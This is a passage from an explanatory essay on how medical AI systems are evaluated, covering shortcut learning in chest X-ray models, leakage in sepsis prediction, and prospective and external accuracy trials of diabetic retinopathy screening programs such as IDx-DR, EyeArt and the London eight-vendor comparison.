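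The researchers then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH had 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 cases, but the shortcut clearly raised the score at the original hospitals without helping elsewhere.

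The problem can still arise when a network is trained at a single hospital. Another network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers made the confounding worse by taking all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 positive images from publications and websites and negative images from one American hospital. Their models lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Swapping the small "left" or "right" marker between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions far more than swapping random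 patches of the same size.

Spectrum bias could also have explained the gap, since published images probably show unusually clear disease. But the gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in them. They also found that models could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam just as well at new hospitals. A model that uses such cues instead of signs of disease could therefore pass an external validation.

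Newer models have the same weakness, though its size is uncertain. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a model pre-trained on X-rays and medical reports. Its AUROC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. They cite a much larger gap for an older model, 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. Large collapses may also be easier to see and more likely to need a drain, which would produce some gap without any shortcut. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of five images the researchers inspected, three were labelled as having no drain but had one.

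Even so, 63% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, whereas an emergency doctor needs help with patients who do not have one yet.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to real X-rays. This raised the predicted probability of unrelated diseases in every existing model tested. Some of the rise may have been correct, because radiologists often saw an enlarged heart in the edited images even when the edit hadn't asked for one. But training a model on both real and edited images improved its accuracy on outside data for five of six diseases, which suggests that the shortcuts were real and at least partly avoidable.

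Showing that a model uses a shortcut is harder than showing that the shortcut exists. A model's internal features may reveal which hospital an image came from even if the model doesn't use that information. Accuracy figures can also miss a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* covered up parts of medical images to see what models relied on, and found that models could use irrelevant regions to detect glaucoma, which the accuracy figures did not reveal.

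### Information that arrives too late

Hospital records can contain the answer that a model is supposed to predict. A discharge code for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is stored with the patient's first blood pressure reading, but staff enter it days later. If developers let the model use the code, it will do very well on old records and fail on the ward. Developers can prevent this kind of leakage by reconstructing exactly what staff could see at the moment of each prediction.

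*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler problem that this does not solve. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood test, the order appears in the record immediately, and a model may legitimately use it. But the model is then partly predicting what the doctor already thinks. In one study the paper cites, models using only administrative data and records of staff activity performed almost as well as published models that also used laboratory results, vital signs and notes.

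They also cite a test of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system. Its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when researchers excluded predictions made after there was evidence that staff were planning treatment. An updated version's AUROC fell much less, from a range of 0.82 to 0.92 across the evaluation to a range of 0.80 to 0.90 when researchers counted only predictions made before the first relevant order. Excluding predictions also changes which patients remain in the analysis, so neither drop measures the doctors' contribution exactly.

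Inputs can also go missing after deployment. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had met preset criteria. For a system that predicted transfers to intensive care, AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, but the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.71, meaning its predicted risks had become too extreme. The loss of calibration was much more strongly associated with missing inputs than with changes in patient demographics. This does not prove that missing inputs were the cause, but a model could plausibly do worse when a recent laboratory result is absent.

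### When the field figure is wrong

Measured accuracy sometimes changes because the measurement is worse. Staff often learn the true outcome only for the people they investigate, and the system may influence whom they investigate.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 benefit claims contain an overpayment. A system flags 200 claims, including 60 of the overpaid ones, so its sensitivity is 60%. Officials check every flagged claim and a tenth of the others. They find all 60 overpayments among the flagged claims and about 4 of the 40 that the system missed. Sensitivity now appears to be 60 out of 64, or 94%. Officials can correct this by multiplying the 4 by ten if they picked the tenth at random, but not if they picked claims that looked suspicious. The positive predictive value, 30%, is right in both cases because officials checked every flagged claim.

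A weaker reference standard can make a good system look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The reference standard is a clinic's records, which miss 20 of the sick people and wrongly list 40 healthy people as sick. If the program's errors are unrelated to those in the records, it flags 72 of the 80 correctly recorded cases and 4 of the 40 false ones. Its sensitivity then appears to be 76 out of 120, or 63%. If the program's errors tend to match those in the records, it can look better than it is.

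Labelling errors are common in large archives. Zech and colleagues used software to extract diagnoses from Mount Sinai's reports, and the software counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Pedersen and colleagues found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of death, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. About 20 die, so the model seems to have predicted twice the true risk. If the hospital then adjusts the model to predict 20%, doctors may stop giving the treatment that kept the risk that low. In policing, predictions can instead increase recorded crime, since officers sent to a flagged area may record crimes there that they would otherwise have missed. A silent trial avoids these effects.

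### Models with equal scores can behave differently

Training a neural network involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that sets its starting point. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many models with about the same test score. These models may behave very differently on new data, but the test gives developers no reason to prefer one over another.

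In one study, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The pattern was similar for ten diabetic retinopathy models, whose AUROC varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of these models had similar calibration on familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

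They also trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, and all scored similarly on the standard test. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models' scores fell by different amounts, so some relied more than others on when and how doctors ordered tests. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the standard test.

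This differs from the pneumonia example, in which using the shortcut raised the score on the home test. When a process is underspecified, developers may be able to remove an unwanted behavior without lowering the test score, but they first have to look for it. Underspecification also means that evidence about one model does not fully apply to a retrained copy, even if the code and data are identical.

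### What a test score can guarantee

A system's accuracy in one place does not guarantee any level of accuracy in another unless we assume something about how the two places are related. Any system that sometimes makes mistakes could be used in a clinic where every patient is like the ones it got wrong, and its accuracy there would be zero.

One possible assumption is that they are similar. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the standard form of this guarantee:

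|accuracy in A − accuracy in B| ≤ d(A, B)

A common choice for d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between P(x, y) in the two places. For the imaginary TB program, the distance between the test site and the clinic where shadows mean less is 0.12, and the error rate rises by exactly 12 percentage points. The clinic with less TB is further from the test site, at 0.16, but the error rate there rises by less than 1 point. The formula is a poor forecast because it gives only the largest possible rise in the error rate.

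The formula is nearly useless for real images. Software can tell Mount Sinai's X-rays from NIH's almost perfectly, so the distance between the two sets is close to 1 and, under the formula, accuracy could differ by almost 100 points. But when Zech and colleagues trained a network at Mount Sinai, its AUROC fell only from 0.802 there to 0.717 at NIH.

More specific assumptions give more useful answers:

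- **Nothing has changed.** If the test cases are a random sample of the people the system will meet, only chance separates the test score from field accuracy.
- **Only the inputs have changed.** Researchers can reweight the test results. The TB program was wrong about 40% of people with shadows and 2.9% of people without. If 65% of people at a new clinic have shadows, its error rate there will be 0.65 × 40% + 0.35 × 2.9%, or 27%. This requires no new diagnoses, but every kind of patient at the clinic must also appear in the test set. No reweighting can help with a camera that the test did not include.
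- **Only the outcome rate has changed.** Sensitivity and specificity carry over, and researchers can recalibrate the predicted probabilities. They multiply the odds of disease for each person by the new odds in the population divided by the old. A shadow at the test site meant a 60% chance of TB, or odds of 1.5. When prevalence falls from 20% to 4%, the population odds fall from 1/4 to 1/24, so the odds for a person with a shadow fall to a sixth of 1.5, which is 0.25, or a 20% chance.
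- **The relation has changed.** Researchers need new cases with known outcomes. With enough of them, they can correct the probabilities, but recalibration cannot restore information that the input no longer carries. At the clinic where shadows mean less, 40% of the TB patients have no shadow to find.

Knowing which of these applies is difficult. A hospital can compare its X-rays with those in the test set, but it must check some diagnoses to confirm that similar X-rays indicate the same conditions.

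Experiments give some reason for optimism. Miller and colleagues trained thousands of models, mostly to classify photographs, and scored them on both old and new test sets. Accuracy was often lower on the new set, but models that did better on the old set nearly always did better on the new one. After the scores were transformed, a straight line relating old scores to new ones explained up to 99.7% of the variation between models. A line also fitted well for satellite images from later years (98.4%). If this pattern holds, the old test is a good way to choose between models. To predict the chosen model's accuracy in the new place, researchers would still need to score some other models there to find the line.

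One of the main exceptions was detecting cancer in tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data and that stained and photographed its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation can even become negative, so that models with better scores on the old data do worse on the new. This can happen when the data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, as medical archives often do. Methods that try to predict accuracy in a new setting without known outcomes are unreliable. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations, where a warning would be most useful.

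## Prospective accuracy trials against a pre-set goal

Nobody can reliably predict a system's accuracy in a new place from its old test results, so the obvious alternative is to measure it there in a prospective accuracy trial. The IDx-DR trial is worth following closely because Abràmoff and colleagues published its protocol, analysis plan and most of its counts. The FDA also relied partly on the trial when it authorised IDx-DR in 2018, the first time the agency had allowed an AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking it.

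### How the IDx-DR trial worked

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices in the United States enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The researchers excluded people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters because the program is meant for people without symptoms.

Each practice chose members of its own staff to run the program. They had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. They took and submitted two photographs of each eye. If the program rejected the images for poor quality, they had up to three attempts, and then three more after widening the patient's pupils with eye drops. A professional photographer then used a different camera to take the stereoscopic photographs and retinal scans for the Wisconsin reading centre.

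None of the readers in Wisconsin, the practices, the company or the statisticians knew the program's results. The contractor that held the locked program also did all its maintenance and kept the images and results in escrow. Nobody analysed the results partway through, so nobody could stop the trial at a favourable moment.

The researchers needed enough people with the disease to measure sensitivity, so the protocol let them recruit higher-risk patients if necessary. A statistician who had seen neither the program's results nor the readers' grades decided when to start this recruitment. The practices then sought people with poorly controlled diabetes, as shown by high blood sugar. Of the people recruited this way, 32% had the disease, compared with 19% of the others.

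This kind of recruitment, called enrichment, can distort both accuracy figures. People with poorly controlled diabetes may have minor abnormalities that the program mistakes for disease. The researchers therefore planned the correction that produced the published specificity of 90.7%. The counts imply a specificity of roughly 87% among the extra recruits.

They planned no such correction for sensitivity, although they expected enrichment to bring in more severe disease, which is easier to detect. Level 35 on the standard severity scale is enough to count as a case, and the program caught everyone at level 43 or above, so its 25 misses were all among the milder cases. About half of the 198 people with the disease came from the extra recruitment, so the published sensitivity may be slightly too high for ordinary patients.

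### What the program had to prove

| | Value the data had to rule out | Value assumed in planning | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

A test of this kind starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data must contradict before the system can pass. The IDx-DR trial had two null hypotheses, that the system's sensitivity was no better than 75% and that its specificity was no better than 77.5%. The researchers set the one-sided error at 2.5%, so a system with a true sensitivity of 75% would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test by luck.

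The figures of 85% and 82.5% had a different job. They were the accuracy that the researchers assumed the program really had when they worked out how many people to enrol. The standard formula is:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the value to rule out and p₁ is the assumed true value. The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% error. The value of z depends on the chance of passing that the researchers want the program to have if p₁ is right. It is 1.04 for an 85% chance and 1.28 for a 90% chance.

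For sensitivity, with values of 75% and 85% and a z of 1.04, the formula gives 149 people with the disease. For specificity, with values of 77.5% and 82.5% and a z of 1.28, it gives 682 people without it. Both match the sample sizes in the trial's plan. Testing specificity takes many more people mainly because the gap between the two values is 5 points instead of 10, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample.

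A program with a true sensitivity of 75% would find about 112 of 149 cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. It would find 122 or more about 3% of the time and 123 or more about 2% of the time. IDx-DR therefore had to find at least 123 cases, or 82.6%, to pass its formal test, so it could have passed with a measured sensitivity below 85%.

The trial had 198 analysable cases. The program had to find 161 of them to rule out a sensitivity of 75%, and it found 173, so it passed. It would have had to find 179 to rule out 85%. A program with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find 173 or more about one time in five.

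Abràmoff and colleagues write that the program exceeded its "superiority endpoints", including 85% for sensitivity. The estimated sensitivity did exceed 85%, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could well be lower than 85%. The claim about specificity is much better supported, because even the lower end of its interval is well above 82.5%.

A bigger trial could have shown whether the sensitivity exceeds 85%. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, then by the same formula an 85% chance of showing this would require about 2,260 people with the disease, or more than 9,000 participants in total. Such a trial would be hard to justify for a difference of two percentage points. The problem is mostly the wording, because a reader who sees "87.2% (>85%)" will probably assume that the trial was designed to prove that the sensitivity exceeds 85%.

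### People without a usable result

The main accuracy figures leave out 73 people: 33 whose images the program could not read and 40 whom the reading centre could not grade. (The FDA's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, gives these numbers in one place but 38 and 35 in another.)

The reading centre did grade the 33 people whom the program could not, and ten of them had the disease. The effect on accuracy depends on what happens to such patients:

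| Treatment of the 33 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as in the main analysis | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Count them as unflagged | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |
| Count them as referred to an eye doctor | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

The last row applies if clinics follow the program's instructions to retest or refer anyone without a result. The middle row applies if clinics send these people home without following up.

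The reading centre could not grade 40 people, so the researchers calculated a worst case in which the program was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity would then have been 80.7%, with a published interval of 76.7% to 84.2%. They point out that this interval still excludes 75%.

That interval looks too narrow, though. A sensitivity of 80.7% implies about 16 extra misses, or 173 of 214 cases found, and a standard calculation for those counts gives an interval of about 75% to 86%. In the worst case, the trial would have come close to failing. The program is very unlikely to have been wrong about all 40 ungraded people, so this is no reason to doubt that it passed. But that many ungraded people are enough to put a result in question when the trial has only 198 cases.

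The 73 people also differed from those in the main analysis. Nearly half (48%) had cloudy lenses or lenses that could not be assessed, compared with 10% in the main analysis. They were more often 65 or older (48% against 31%) and more often Black (47% against 28%). Abràmoff and colleagues describe only the difference in lenses as significant, but a simple comparison of the percentages suggests that chance would not easily explain the other two either. If the program is less often able to read the eyes of some groups, its accuracy on readable eyes will not reflect this.

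The small number of unreadable results also depended on the staff's patience. About 27% of participants needed at least two repeat attempts. Eye drops were needed for 24%, so a busy practice that skipped them would have no result for nearly a quarter of its patients.

Including or excluding unreadable images can determine whether a system meets a target. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, took 80% as the sensitivity that a good screening test should ideally exceed. Sensitivity was 80.4% without the participants whose images were ungradable and 77.5% with them. The researchers had switched off the feature that asks the operator to retake a poor photograph, so ordinary use might produce fewer ungradable images.

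### Why sensitivity was 87% and not 97%

Abràmoff and colleagues expected the program to do worse than the almost identical version had in the laboratory, and they suggest three causes. First, the reference standard was stricter, because the Wisconsin readers saw more than twice as much of the retina as the program did and could use stereo images to detect swelling. Second, the clinic staff took poorer photographs than the professionals. Third, the way the trial enrolled patients made spectrum bias less likely.

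If the reference standard explains the whole difference, the laboratory figure was too high from the start. Better training or a better camera could recover some of the lost sensitivity if poor photographs are the cause.

The program flagged 28 of the 29 people in whom the readers saw swelling on the photographs, so swelling that is visible only in stereo can explain at most one of the 25 misses. Signs of disease outside the program's field of view could explain more of them. The researchers could have separated the causes by asking the Wisconsin readers to grade the clinic photographs as well. If the readers also found nothing on them, the misses would be due to the photographs rather than the program.

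Eye doctors do not score well against this standard either. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies tested different patients, so the comparison is rough, but a program that finds 87% of cases probably misses fewer than many ordinary eye examinations do.

### EyeArt and AEYE-DS

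The FDA cleared a second program, EyeArt, in 2020. According to the agency's summary, its maker, Eyenuk, enrolled people at primary care and eye clinics and used the same reading centre as the IDx-DR trial. The analysis included 655 of the 942 people who consented. Most of the others were excluded because they came from specialist retina clinics, already had a record of retinopathy or were too young. These exclusions made the group more like the program's intended users.

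EyeArt gives a separate result for each eye. The FDA's summary divides the results into four groups, by type of clinic and by whether the clinics could seek out higher-risk patients at the time. Sensitivity ranged from 93% to 100%, and specificity from 85% to 92%. The group with 100% sensitivity had only 11 diseased eyes. Across all four groups, EyeArt found 168 of 178 diseased eyes, or 94%.

That total leaves out ten diseased eyes that the program could not read. If they count as misses, sensitivity falls to 89%. As with IDx-DR, counting them as misses is too harsh if clinics refer everyone without a result, but the drop shows that how unreadable eyes are counted can matter more than the difference between two competing products.

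Eyenuk also tested whether EyeArt's results depend on who takes the photograph. When three operators photographed the same people, the results for more than mild disease agreed in 90% of eyes. In a similar study of IDx-DR, 24 people each went through the process ten times with different operators and cameras. The program gave 23 of them the same result every time, apart from a few unreadable images. The two studies are not directly comparable, because they chose their participants differently and half of the 24 people in the IDx-DR study had the disease. But a patient near the cut-off may get a different result on a different day, and a single accuracy figure does not measure that variation.

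AEYE Health's *Pivotal Prospective Clinical Trial to Demonstrate the Efficacy and Safety of AEYE-DS* (2021) called for at least 66 people with the disease and 265 without it. With only 66 cases, a program needs a true sensitivity of about 94% to have an 80% chance of ruling out the goal of 82%, so the company evidently expected AEYE-DS to do very well.

It did, although the trial ended up with only 57 cases. A program with a true sensitivity of 88%, which is above the goal and slightly above IDx-DR's result, would have had only about a one-in-six chance of passing. Many adequate systems therefore fail small trials. When a system passes, its measured accuracy is more likely than usual to overstate its true accuracy, because a less lucky result would have failed.

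The public copy of the AEYE-DS protocol is version 3.4, dated 24 November 2021. According to the FDA's summary on Innolitics, enrolment ended that month and the goals were "pre-defined". There is no particular reason to doubt that, but a protocol dated the month enrolment ended cannot prove it. Publishing the first version as well as the last would easily fix this.

Prospective results across a wider set of products have mostly been good. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* combined 15 prospective studies that compared the programs with trained human graders. In the ten datasets that counted patients rather than eyes, covering 45,785 people, pooled sensitivity was 95% and pooled specificity was 92%. Graders who see the same photographs as the program are an easier standard to match than the Wisconsin readers were, which may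 partly explain why IDx-DR's sensitivity looks low beside these figures.

### Google's system in Thailand

In a prospective study at several Thai screening sites, Google's retinopathy program matched the performance of retina specialists while screening patients in real time. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published the study in 2022, and a 2026 review in Retinal Physician describes it. The program has become a common example of AI that works in the laboratory and struggles in the clinic, mainly because of earlier, less favourable observations that Emma Beede and colleagues made in Thai clinics and published in 2020.

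According to the review, the program rejected between 8% and 39% of images as too poor to read, and bad lighting, weak internet connections and disrupted routines affected the screening.

Both findings can be true because the accuracy figures cover only the images the program accepts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the program rejects the images of 30% of patients, regardless of disease, and has a sensitivity of 90% on the rest. It finds 63 of the 70 cases whose images it accepts. If the clinic refers everyone with rejected images, specialists can find the other 30 cases, but they also have to see 270 people without the disease. If the clinic doesn't follow up on rejected images, 37 of the 100 cases are missed, even though a published sensitivity of 90% would be correct.

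Better rooms, cameras and connections can reduce rejections without any change to the program. Google's software was later used on a far larger scale in southern India, where it had screened more than 600,000 people by the time *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* appeared.

### Choosing the best system without a pass mark

A prospective study doesn't have to set a goal. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested commercial programs in and around Chandigarh in northern India. They then installed the best one at a community health centre in Moga, a district of Punjab.

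The researchers invited five companies. One declined, and another, whose product had FDA authorisation, left after an interim analysis showed low specificity. The researchers tested the remaining three programs on photographs of 500 eyes, 133 of which had retinopathy. One program flagged 446 of the eyes, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 14%. Another had a sensitivity of 60%. The researchers chose the third, which had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%.

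Duggal and colleagues report no minimum accuracy that a program had to reach. The closest they come is assuming a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 86% to calculate the sample size. They mention the 85% figure from the IDx-DR trial only in their discussion, and acknowledge that the chosen program fell short of it. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Indian study counted even mild retinopathy as disease. Duggal and colleagues also describe the study as prospectively registered, but the registration number is from October 2022, after both phases had ended.

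The program used in Moga differed slightly from the one the researchers had tested. On the advice of an oversight committee, they had asked the company to train it to recognise stages of disease and swelling of the central retina, and to follow referral guidelines. The company finished the changes within four months, and the health centre used the new version on 343 patients between February and June 2022.

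In the published field results, sensitivity for any retinopathy apparently rose from 68% to 99.6%, while specificity fell from 96% to 64.7%. Duggal and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra training and suggest that cataracts caused the fall.

These figures cannot be right. The program flagged 124 eyes, and the human graders found retinopathy in 189. Even if every flag was correct, sensitivity could not be higher than 124 out of 189, or 66%. The labels in the table have almost certainly been swapped, for the predictive values as well as for sensitivity and specificity:

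| | Published | With the labels swapped | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.6% | 64.7% | 119 of 184 |
| Specificity | 64.7% | 99.6% | 451 of 453 |
| Positive predictive value | 87.4% | 98.3% | 119 of 121 |
| Negative predictive value | 98.3% | 87.4% | 451 of 516 |

The counts in the last column are reconstructed, but they fit the published results well. They add up to 637 eyes, one more than the human graders could read, and they reproduce the published kappa of 0.72, a measure of agreement beyond chance. They include slightly fewer flags and cases than the published totals, perhaps because some eyes lacked one of the two results.

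On this reading, the program's accuracy hardly changed. Its sensitivity was 68% in the test and 65% in the field, and its specificity was very high in both. The test correctly predicted that the program would miss about a third of the eyes with retinopathy in the field. Since accuracy did not improve and specificity did not fall, we would not need extra training or cataracts to explain the results.

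The program did better at detecting disease serious enough to refer, with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 98%, which agree with the paper's counts. But it identified only 9 of the 34 eyes with swelling of the central retina.

Picking the best of three programs only shows that the other two were worse. Installing the program may still have been reasonable, because where few people get an eye examination, finding 79% of the serious cases could be much better than finding almost none. The researchers could have made that argument beforehand and set a goal to match, and health officials could then have debated whether 79% was enough.

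### What an accuracy trial leaves open

Even a large trial gives little information about any one clinic. The IDx-DR trial had about 20 people with the disease per practice. If sensitivity were really 87% at all ten practices and each had exactly 20 cases, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one would record a sensitivity of 70% or lower. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of site, but with so few cases they could easily have missed a practice where the program did badly.

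An accuracy trial also measures only how well a program detects its target disease. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the program did not flag 6 of them. These were not errors, since the program is not meant to detect glaucoma. But an eye doctor might have noticed the enlarged cup, so a patient who skips an eye examination because of a clear result could miss the chance to have it found, and sensitivity figures do not include that loss.

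The patient also has to act on a correct result. In Moga, the health centre referred 64 people to an ophthalmologist. A month later, the researchers reached 28 of them by phone, and only 9 of those 28 had followed the advice. Several of the others said they had been busy with the harvest.

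## Re-testing finished systems on records from other sites

Prospective trials are slow and expensive, and many hospitals already hold thousands of old cases with known diagnoses. In an external validation, researchers run a finished product on these records and compare its answers with the diagnoses.

Stored records are available in large numbers, which reduces the margin of error. The IDx-DR trial had 198 people with the disease, so its sensitivity estimate had a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 24,000 cases, the margin is less than half a point. Researchers can also run competing programs on the same cases, so differences between patients cannot explain differences in the scores.

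### Seven retinopathy programs and US veterans

Clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs photograph the eyes of veterans with diabetes and send the images to human graders. Aaron Lee and colleagues collected 311,604 of these images, taken of 23,724 veterans at clinics around Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. Five companies supplied seven programs for testing, one of which had FDA authorisation. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, the University of Washington's summary of their 2021 paper, calls the results surprisingly weak.

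Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Depending on the program, between 6% and 17% of the people it did not flag needed a referral.

Expert ophthalmologists then regraded some of the images, so the researchers could also score the original human graders. Only one program matched the graders on both sensitivity (80.5%) and specificity (81.3%). Two others had a higher sensitivity than the graders. One program found only 74% of people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, significantly fewer than the graders found. The researchers identified the programs only as A to G, so a hospital cannot use the results to choose a product.

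The programs had to analyse every image, whatever its quality. In the main comparison with the experts, images too poor to grade and images showing mild retinopathy both counted as needing referral, so a program made an error if it classified an ungradable image as healthy. A company that left poor images out of its own tests would not discover such errors.

The programs also performed differently in Seattle and Atlanta. The University of Washington suggests that differences in demographics and in how common the disease was could explain this.

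### Eight retinopathy programs in England

A later comparison in north-east London, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), named the products. Eight of the 25 invited vendors took part. The researchers ran their programs on about 1.2 million images from 202,886 consecutive visits to the local National Health Service (NHS) screening programme in 2021 and 2022. No vendor had trained a program on these images or could see the human grades. The reference standard was the final grade for the worse eye, after up to three trained people had looked at the images.

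The researchers wanted to know whether a program could screen the images first, so that human graders would need to check only the visits it flagged.

| Program | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity if ungradable visits count as cases | Share of visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% | 95.9% | 73% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 60.2% | 97.8% | 48% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 39.9% | 92.3% | 65% |
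| OphtAI | 89.8% | 74.5% | 83.5% | 34% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 56.0% | 83.0% | 50% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% | 75.2% | 23% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 75.4% | 78.5% | 33% |

The NHS expects its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. Six programs met the sensitivity threshold, two met the specificity threshold, and only Remidio met both. Low specificity matters less here because a human grader would check the flags before any flagged patient went to hospital. The programs' specificity was also lower because they flagged any retinopathy, and flags for disease too mild for referral were counted as wrong. Even so, NEC flagged 61% of the visits where the graders had found no retinopathy at all, compared with 4% for MONA.

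Some of the spread in the table comes from different operating thresholds. Six of the programs had a second approved threshold, meant for more severe disease, at which they wrongly flagged fewer people but also found fewer cases. Thresholds cannot explain all of the spread, because EyeArt found more cases than DRISTi and also wrongly flagged fewer people.

In its FDA trial, EyeArt found 94% of diseased eyes and had a specificity of 85% to 92%. In London, its sensitivity was higher and its specificity much lower. We would expect this difference from a program set to flag milder disease, so it is not good evidence that EyeArt became less accurate.

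For severe disease, the programs' results were much closer together. They flagged 96.7% to 99.8% of visits with moderate-to-severe retinopathy and 95.8% to 99.5% of those with proliferative retinopathy. The first human graders had marked 95.4% and 95.8% of these visits, respectively, for referral. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the programs did as well as the graders or better.

That comparison favours the programs, because they only had to flag some retinopathy, while the graders had to recognise that it was serious. The graders noticed some retinopathy in 99.4% of the moderate-to-severe cases and 98.4% of the proliferative ones. Only NEC and EyeArt matched both figures. The reference standard, however, favours the graders, because a second person checked only 10% of the visits that the initial grader had considered clear. Many of the initial graders' misses would therefore have gone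 unnoticed.

Ungradable images made a large difference for some programs. The published percentages imply that human graders marked about 5,600 visits "ungradable", and that EyeArt flagged about 96% of these and MONA about 36%. If the NHS relied on MONA's output alone, most of these patients would get an all-clear based on images that trained people could not read.

### Differences between groups of patients

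South Asian patients made 39% of the London visits, White patients 32% and Black patients 17%. DRISTi found 91% of the White patients who needed referral and 84% of the Black patients who did. Among patients who did not need referral, it wrongly flagged 54% of White patients and 38% of Black patients. A lower cut-off for White patients would produce the same pattern. EyeArt had nearly equal sensitivity in the two groups but wrongly flagged a higher share of Black patients (48%) than of White patients (36%).

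Age had a larger effect on some programs. MONA's sensitivity was 90% for people under 30 and 76% for people aged 75 and over. With ungradable visits counted as cases, the figures were 87% and 59%. Cataracts and small pupils make older people's eyes harder to photograph, and the human graders also missed more disease in this group.

Rudnicka and colleagues describe performance as equitable, which is mostly right for moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease, where a program's sensitivity typically varied by less than 2 points between groups. But most of the variation occurred among people who had mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina, and they made up about three-quarters of those who needed referral. Human graders also disagree more about these cases, so some of the differences may come from the reference standard.

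The London programs scored much higher than those in the veterans' study, but at least part of the gap came from differences between the studies rather than better technology. The London staff had dilated patients' pupils and taken at least two photographs of each eye under a national protocol. Mild retinopathy did not count as a case in London, and the main figures left out ungradable images. With those images included, sensitivity ranged from 75% to 98%.

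### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the medical record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. The software can include the Epic Sepsis Model, which regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis so that staff can start treatment early. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%), and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

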